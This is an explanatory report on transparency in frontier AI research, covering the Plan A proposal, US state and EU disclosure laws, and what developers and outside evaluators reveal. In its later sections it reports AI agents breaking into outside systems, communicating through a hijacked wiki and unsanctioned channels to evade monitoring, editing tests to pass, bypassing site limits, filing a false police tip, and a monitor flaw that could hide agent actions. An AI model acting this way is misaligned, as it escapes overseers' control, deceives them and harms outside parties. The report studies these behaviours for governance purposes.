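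However, the percentages do not measure how quickly the methods would leak. Total research transparency would reveal most of them immediately, whereas a departing researcher might pass on the same idea a year later. If a year's delay were enough for regulators to understand and prepare for a dangerous method, filtering would be more useful than the percentages imply.

### Why the project fears poor regulation more

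The project recommends the arrangement that would leak the most information because it is more concerned about bad decisions by governments and companies than about covert projects. Regulators under Plan A would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to develop, which training methods to ban, and whether a new method's safety benefits justify making models more capable. They would often have to choose between risks. For example, a new design might be easier for researchers to interpret but also help covert projects by learning from fewer examples.

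If research stayed secret, the only experts with up-to-date evidence would be employees of the companies that officials were trying to regulate. Officials could show the evidence to rival companies, which would gladly point out a competitor's recklessness but would also want to avoid rules for the whole industry. If research were published, anyone could write a risk analysis, including academics with no stake in the outcome, and judges and legislators could see whether a regulator had treated a company fairly.

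The governments could check that both were keeping the agreement without publishing the research. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to verify what a datacentre has done while keeping business secrets and customer data confidential. The operator stores its records and gives the inspector a signed fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Later, the inspector picks some records at random. The operator feeds them into a secure system that checks them and releases only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit.

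All four of the project's arrangements would let the United States and China check on each other, so the argument for total research transparency over filtered transparency depends on whether a larger audience would improve the rules. This seems plausible for technical questions where small groups miss things, but regulators could read an excellent public analysis and still follow their political interests. The project can roughly quantify the leaks, but its expectation that regulation would improve is a judgement about politics.

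### What covert projects could do with published research

Alexander explains that Plan A assumes each country will try to cheat. If China or the United States hid the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not find, the project calculates that the country would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. In the scenario, a covert program has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2029, while AI research elsewhere uses about 100 million. With about 1/200 of that computing power, the covert program would progress slowly even with access to every published method.

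This reassurance depends on chips remaining scarce and necessary. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argued that researchers with unrestricted communication would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Regulating giant datacentres would then come too late, because very many people could use the method.

Another commenter in the discussion thought this unlikely, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Under the plan, regulators would also try to make such discoveries rarer by encouraging companies to improve models mainly with more chips, and to prefer algorithmic progress that is hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks. But the project accepts that if someone discovers a fundamentally better approach, covert projects would learn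 of it at once.

Publishing a method is also irreversible, because other countries would keep what they had learned even if governments later restricted publication. Governments that began with filtered transparency could still open the research up later. When officials are very unsure which policy is right, this is a reason to start with the more restrictive one. But secrecy can also lead to irreversible mistakes if it stops outsiders from warning about a dangerous model before a company deploys it.

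The consequences would be most serious if the agreement collapsed. Plan A calls for building many more chips while holding back the research that would make the most dangerous use of them. Tom Davidson, a critic discussed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, worries that this creates "dry tinder", a store of computing power that companies could suddenly redirect. They would also start from nearly the same published methods, so none would have much of a lead. The plan's main safeguard is that each country could destroy the other's computing power if the other broke the agreement. This threat might deter a government from leaving, but it would be dangerous to rely on if one did.

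### Restricting ideas to cleared researchers

The commenter who feared a more efficient method wanted almost the opposite of total research transparency. Since the Second World War, the US government has restricted what experts may publish about sensitive military uses of radar, and it restricts knowledge of nuclear weapons even more. The commenter proposed similar rules for AI. Only people who had passed a security investigation would have access to advanced methods, and sharing them with anyone else would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither government felt shut out.

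The commenter expected these rules to slow research drastically and considered this their main benefit. Progress in AI has depended on researchers sharing ideas freely, as Google did when it published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A ban on sharing would make each laboratory rediscover what the others already knew.

Kokotajlo replied that the idea would have some benefits, but that the usual objections to restricting speech applied and the public would find it harder to assess AI risks and developers' safety cases. He was open to the stricter approach if governments were willing and someone could reduce these drawbacks. Another commenter pointed out that the two governments would still know about any breakthrough. Each could then run powerful systems in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't.

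The critic accepted that this would still be very bad, estimating a 95% chance of human extinction within three years of such a breakthrough, but argued that any delay was worth having. The two sides disagree mostly about what to do with the time. The critic wants nearly all frontier research to stop and sees little value in helping people choose between projects that should not go ahead. Kokotajlo expects some research to continue, so he wants the people judging it to have as much evidence as possible. Readers have good reason to prefer openness if they think regulators can reliably separate safe research from dangerous research, and to prefer the radar rules if they doubt it.

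### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Developers could also be open about some things and secretive about others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals, because he expected them to have different effects. He thought more openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term, but he was confident that only some of these kinds would be beneficial when advanced AI arrives.

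Bostrom considered openness about safety methods and goals plausibly good for both present and future generations. If one developer publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, others can use it to make their own models safer. Publishing a model's goals gives outsiders a chance to object, or can reassure them that the developer doesn't plan to use the model against them.

Bostrom was more worried about openness on code and science, and possibly on capabilities, because it could make the race closer. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and wants to spend four months on a safety test. It can run the test and still finish first if its methods are secret, but if publishing them has cut its lead to two weeks, it will lose the race by running the test. Bostrom feared that competition could become so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that caused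 a delay or made its model less capable.

Total research transparency would open all of these categories except the weights and some of the data. The AI Futures Project can answer Bostrom's concern by pointing out that under Plan A, regulators limit the pace for everyone, so a company would not lose the race by stopping for four months. This is a good answer while the agreement holds, but if the agreement fails, developers will be in the close race Bostrom feared.

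His argument also assumes that the leader would spend its six months on safety. If a company used them to extend its lead or release a product early, secrecy would not have improved safety. Publication could help the least careful developers most, since a company that invests heavily in safety may have better methods for the others to copy. Without an agreement to slow down, Bostrom's distinctions support something closer to Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures of 2024, which left training methods private.

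### Property, profit and the American lead

Krier, who leads policy development on AGI at Google DeepMind, objects to the proposal partly because it would take something valuable from its owners. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that compulsory disclosure goes far beyond the ordinary transparency one can reasonably demand of AI companies, and that Plan A is explicitly meant to weaken property rights and commercial incentives.

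The reply accepts much of the factual claim. It predicts that the plan would dramatically reduce AI companies' profits in the short run, and names total research transparency as one of the two main causes. It denies that the plan amounts to nationalisation, since private companies would still own their datacentres and sell their models. It also argues that, without the plan, profits would fall to zero if AI killed everyone. That last point will not persuade anyone who thinks such a disaster unlikely. The reply never mentions compensating the companies for their lost secrets. One commenter found the denial disingenuous and thought the plan sounded like nationalisation in practice.

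Krier also disputes that publication would spread the benefits of AI. The AI Futures Project expects other companies to catch up once they can read the leaders' methods and the frontier stops accelerating. Krier likens limiting progress in order to spread it to calling rent control a housing supply policy. He thinks governments that want more people to benefit should reward companies for building and adopting useful products. The project replies that AI at the level of top human experts would spread quickly enough without further encouragement, and that racing on to superhuman systems would be a terrible mistake.

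The history of AI companies gives mixed evidence on whether transparency would weaken the incentive to invent. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in 2024 that leading companies used to publish their breakthroughs but, after ChatGPT's release, told employees to keep their work secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers. AI research clearly advanced during the open years, so invention does not require secrecy. But companies could choose what to publish then, and they became secretive once more money was at stake. A duty to publish everything would probably discourage some expensive research, which is an aim of the plan.

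Krier considers it misleading to present the plan as open while it bans the release of advanced models' weights. The project answers that published code is harder to misuse than weights. A criminal with a finished model needs relatively little computing power to train away its refusals, while one with only the code must train a new model from scratch. The difference is substantial for someone with a few thousand chips but smaller for a state that can afford the training run. Kokotajlo has since said that Plan A would still work tolerably well without the ban on open weights.

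The United States would also lose a good part of its lead over China, and the AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the proposal for this reason. Alexander thinks China would accept because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn estimates the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and doubts that China would accept such an invasive agreement to close it. Kokotajlo replied that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal. If China catches up, it will have less reason to ask for shared research, even though the United States will have less to lose by sharing it.

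Some people who object to other parts of Plan A support its call for openness. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that he loved its push for transparency and for sharing AI more widely. 1a3orn criticises the plan for lacking a procedure for settling disputes, but welcomes the idea that outsiders should understand how developers train their models. He thinks people cannot make sense of AI without reproducible open science, and is glad to see AI safety advocates move away from secrecy, but he is unsure about how the AI Futures Project would put this into practice.

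### Cotra's qualified support

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the METR risk report, described how little its questionnaires could uncover. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

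Even when a company gave METR much closer access, confidentiality kept the findings from most of METR's staff. One METR employee spent three weeks testing the company's systems from the inside and could not tell his own manager how the work was going. Total research transparency would let him discuss a strange result with anyone from the first day, including engineers at a rival company, who might recognise it immediately.

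Cotra also expects openness to make rules easier to write. Regulators who rely on questionnaires must define a forbidden practice precisely, or a company can answer truthfully while doing something very similar. If outsiders can see the training, a vaguer rule may be enough, because they can object when a company violates the rule's intent. The companies' stated intention not to put too much training pressure on chains of thought is one vague rule of this kind. Outsiders can't judge whether a company has kept to it without seeing how it trained the model, and even then people may disagree about how much is too much.

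Her support is qualified because she doubts that governments will adopt the proposal. They would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to hand over very valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its advantage over China. A commenter on the reply to Krier likewise could not see total research transparency working without much deeper international cooperation. One of Plan A's authors answered that the plan does not depend on total transparency and could use filtered transparency instead. He still thought full openness was the best option and could be achieved if enough people pushed for it.

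Cotra thinks the world will most likely have to settle for a narrower system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She is especially hopeful about embedded evaluators and believes this approach can accomplish a lot. But she warns that anything less than total research transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the AI systems they come to depend on.

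## What AI developers publish now, by law and by choice

American and European laws on frontier AI require much less than total research transparency. Developers must publish some documents, which they write themselves, and send others to regulators in confidence. Of the three American state laws, only California's imposes duties already. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of Illinois's duties begin a year later. Companies also voluntarily publish some facts about their research, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in September 2026.

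### What Californian law makes public

The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places most of the duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

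The framework that large developers must publish covers catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. Developers must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

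The act lets developers decide how much risk is too much. A company could adopt a lax framework and comply with it fully, but it would have to publish the framework, and breaking it would violate the law.

Developers must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. Much of the required content is basic, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They don't have to publish the tests themselves or any transcripts of what the model did.

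Under the act, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone else for a purpose other than development or evaluation. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore never requires a transparency report, however capable it is. The company must explain in its framework how it handles internal use in general, but it doesn't have to tell the public that a particular model exists.

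Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They do not need approval before redacting. Readers can see that something is missing but can't check whether the developer had to remove it.

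The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

### What only the state sees

Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

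Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, because the legislature thought that publishing them could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents. The law covers so few companies that this report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

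The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is very high. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model could break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, without meeting any of these conditions.

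### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording, including its computing threshold, definition of an incident and permitted redactions. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Developers need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

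New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, and it publishes a list of those that have filed. Its new AI office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the state could expand what the public sees without passing another law.

Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as the first state to do so. Auditors must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and they will assess internal controls and compliance with the act. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says developers must post a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. This resembles filtered transparency, though the auditors will judge compliance and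 need not explain the company's research to the public.

The main documents that the three laws require are as follows.

| Document | Trigger | Who sees it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | The public, with redactions | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions | By the day of release |
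| Summary of risks from internal use (California and New York) | The developer's own assessment of those risks | State officials | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | A critical safety incident | State officials | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Independent audit (Illinois only) | Being a large frontier developer, from 2028 | The public, with redactions, and state officials | Yearly; posted within 30 days of receipt |

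All three laws also protect whistleblowers or rely on existing protections for them. Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York. Its ban on false statements begins in 2027, before the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports take effect.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data. Blankvoort and colleagues found that three large companies were not meeting this requirement. The summary can be general enough to protect trade secrets. Developers give more detailed technical documents to the European AI Office if it asks for them.

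Stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories commit to sending the office a report on each model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that this report must describe how the developer has used the model, including in building and evaluating other models. But the paper finds that neither the code nor California's act specifies which facts about internal use to disclose or publish.

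The code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The public therefore sees less than the AI Office does. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much larger than in the American states. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

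### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI, and its members disagree about whether one should replace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has since sought comments on a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state ones. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

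Federal pressure may have stopped a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

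The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes public disclosure requirements much like those in state laws, with audits like those in Illinois and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The largest companies would also have to hire licensed verifiers, who could at any time examine unredacted records unavailable to the public.

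That version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But on 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to preserve stricter state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still in committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

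Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, argues for a single national standard because inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. His argument is weaker for frontier transparency than for AI law in general, because the three state laws have very similar requirements and put their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to satisfy all three. Supporters of the state laws also have a practical reason for starting with disclosure, since AEI argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

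### What OpenAI chose to reveal

Companies have published some information about their research that goes well beyond these duties. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, reports that by mid-August its coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human in its research organisation worked. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

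The 3.1 figure measures time, so an agent that spends all day watching a training run counts the same as one that spends it fixing serious bugs. OpenAI warned that research would probably not speed up as much as such figures suggest. It also reported that in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

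OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a pause in training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training and then restored it with more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other training continued, including runs to test the new security measures.

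On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. Outsiders could not have learned from a public announcement of the restrictions that OpenAI's overall training had barely slowed. Pausing a single model may therefore do little to slow a developer's overall work.

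But OpenAI selected these facts and published them about a month after the events. Days before the release, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI also described six previously unreported incidents that month.

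Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered the wiki case similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases and promised to propose one. This claim has some basis, because the legal definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most misbehaviour that does no serious harm. But an agent that finds an unexpected way to communicate can be important evidence about future risks even if nobody is hurt, and without a standard, the developer decides whether such a case is similar enough to earlier ones to omit.

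OpenAI thinks the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Until then, it plans to keep publishing while protecting security and proprietary information.

### What Anthropic chose to reveal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI.

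Anthropic also tested whether models could make better research decisions than people. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model the previous November. Because Anthropic picked moments when the humans had gone wrong, the result is better evidence that models have improved than that they outperform researchers. The test also relied on one Claude model to judge others.

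In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development and that about 30,000 agents were at work. It also reported how much computing power it uses for safety monitoring. The 26% figure depends heavily on what counts as leading. For example, a model that carries out a whole experiment might not qualify if leading requires choosing the question.

Readers can't use these releases to rank the two companies, because OpenAI compared the hours worked by agents and people, while Anthropic measured shares of code and of research. A common measure would help. A company that chooses its own measure can also stop reporting it when the trend becomes embarrassing.

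The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses one set of questions to score many developers out of 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same developers became less open. Still, the scores offer little evidence of a steady voluntary move toward openness.

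### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 disclosures about models that developers use for important internal work, including models also available to customers. The disclosures cover capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. The main ones on capabilities, use and safeguards have the following benefits and risks.

| Disclosure | Benefit | Risk |
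|---|---|---|
| How internal models are related to public ones | Outsiders can infer what safety training the models have had | Competitors may learn of a new training run long before release |
| Scores on tests of programming and AI research | Sudden gains in ability become easier to notice | The tests are expensive to run well and may soon be too easy |
| Share of internal computing that these models use | Outsiders can estimate how fast the company is automating research | Competitors learn its strategy and may speed up in response |
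| Tasks the models perform | Outsiders can identify risky uses, such as producing training data | Competitors may copy the company's methods |
| How long models work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how large an accident might be | The company may attract criticism or regulators' attention |
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how closely people supervise the models | Low figures may damage the company's reputation |
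| Safeguards and how the company has tested them | Outsiders have more reason to trust the safeguards | Attackers or a misaligned model may learn how to evade them |

On governance, the proposal would have developers disclose which uses they prohibit, roughly how many employees have access, and how they respond to worrying behaviour. Outsiders could then notice when a company broke its own rules. The proposal asks only for the approximate number and seniority of employees with access, whereas a detailed list might also help a thief choose a target.

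The paper argues that companies can manage most of the risks by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors. For example, they could delay news of a new model family, or report computing use as a relative change instead of an exact amount. They could update test scores after each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. The paper acknowledges that regulators may still dislike what they find, but argues that companies benefit from discovering problems early.

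This is a sensible compromise for regulators, but the public would lose some of the most useful information. Details of how independently models work, and where they fit into the training of new ones, would go mainly to trusted assessors. Companies can publish more than broad summaries. OpenAI's September release broke down agents' work by type and reported how often people intervened, but it didn't give the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That share would be more informative about control than the number of hours agents work.

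### How little of the process is visible

Suppose a developer discovers in March that a model in post-training is cheating by editing its programming tests. Staff start using the model in April, and customers get it in September. California might receive one or two confidential summaries about internal use before the release, but they would cover the cheating only if the developer had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report the cheating as an incident only if it met the narrow definition of one.

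The public would get its first required report on the model in September, six months after the discovery. It would summarise the results of risk assessments without showing the training process that led to them. The developer would write the report itself, and if it did not consider the cheating relevant to catastrophic risk, it could obey Californian law without ever telling the public about it.

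Voluntary releases can reveal more of the process, as OpenAI's figures on its training pause did, but the developer chooses what to release and when. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might find the edited tests while checking whether the developer had followed its safety framework. The developer could then redact the finding from the public version if it judged that publishing it would reveal a trade secret.

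## Whether what is shown is true and complete

A developer can mislead people without publishing a false statement. Suppose a company accurately reports that its new model passes 94% of a set of programming tests, but omits that the model passed a fifth of the tests by editing them. Readers will think the model programs and behaves better than it does. California bans both false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general could not object to this omission without first finding out about the edited tests.

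### Four ways to mislead without lying

A company can mislead readers, even by accident, when it publishes true facts but leaves out others that would change their conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The second search makes the count of four fairly credible, but readers of the July report could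 not have known it was incomplete.

Counts of incidents at OpenAI are harder to reconcile. In September the company described six it had not reported before. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state and the company may define an incident differently, but readers cannot check this from a few examples the company chose.

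Vague statements mislead by letting readers fill in the details. Many developers' safety frameworks use words such as "severe" to describe the risks the developer would refuse to take, but give no measurable condition, so a reader may imagine a much stricter limit than the company intends to apply. Sometimes there are good reasons to be vague. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had misused real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It left out the organisations' names and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact on the real world, but readers could not ask the unnamed agencies whether they agreed.

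In one case, a model found a flaw in a university's server and ran commands on it to finish a calculation. In another, a model submitted a real government form after losing access to its practice copy. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Claude Mythos 5 twice used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money. Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

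Delay misleads people by leaving them with an outdated picture. Readers know more about one example because the Philadelphia police published their own account. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

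Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. A reporting deadline would have done little to shorten those 72 days. California's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents starts when the developer discovers one, and a false tip that harmed nobody would not have counted as one. Outsiders could have found the tip in July if the transcripts had been public and someone had looked through them.

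People can also move work to where it leaves no record, or none that outsiders can see. Staff who know that auditors read a chat channel might discuss a worrying result by phone. AI agents have already done something similar. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) says that before the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel. Investigators evidently recovered the traffic, since they could count it, but an observer watching only the channels OpenAI had set up would not have seen the agents coordinating.

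### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sought evidence beyond companies' own accounts. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how staff used the models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The companies are unlikely to have welcomed this finding, but their control over the process did not prevent METR from publishing it.

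The companies that answered METR's questionnaire could shape the evidence. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about risk before it wrote the questionnaire, so it fixed the questions before seeing any answers. The companies' lawyers and communications staff then vetted the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. This kept the full evidence within a small group at METR for months.

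A company could answer every question truthfully in such a process and still leave out the most important fact. For example, all four companies denied using neuralese, but a company could have said this honestly even if it had found another way of training that made its models' written reasoning less reliable. METR could partly check claims about the models' behaviour by testing them directly, but it had little evidence to compare with the companies' descriptions of how they trained the models.

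Companies have also controlled the wording of individual evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to the risk report's questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post, so readers could judge how independent the evaluation was.

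### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can follow up on surprising answers and find things the company doesn't know. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI did not know about this vulnerability, so even honest answers to a questionnaire would not have revealed it. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

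The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not reveal that OpenAI had redacted anything.

The same two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to Reuters, they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They noticed gaps in the transcripts they had received, and a more complete set arrived only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have based their findings on incomplete records. The gaps may have been unintentional, since Anthropic overlooked transcripts when searching its own files.

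METR and Redwood said that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. Apart from confidential information that OpenAI redacted, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they said that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their choices. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle even if its contract guarantees its independence. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should weaken this incentive a little, because developers will have to let an auditor in, although they can still choose among qualified ones.

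### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the two said that Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

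The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be the fact that a reader most needs. For example, competitors would value a network design that makes a model more capable, but everyone else would be alarmed if it also made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

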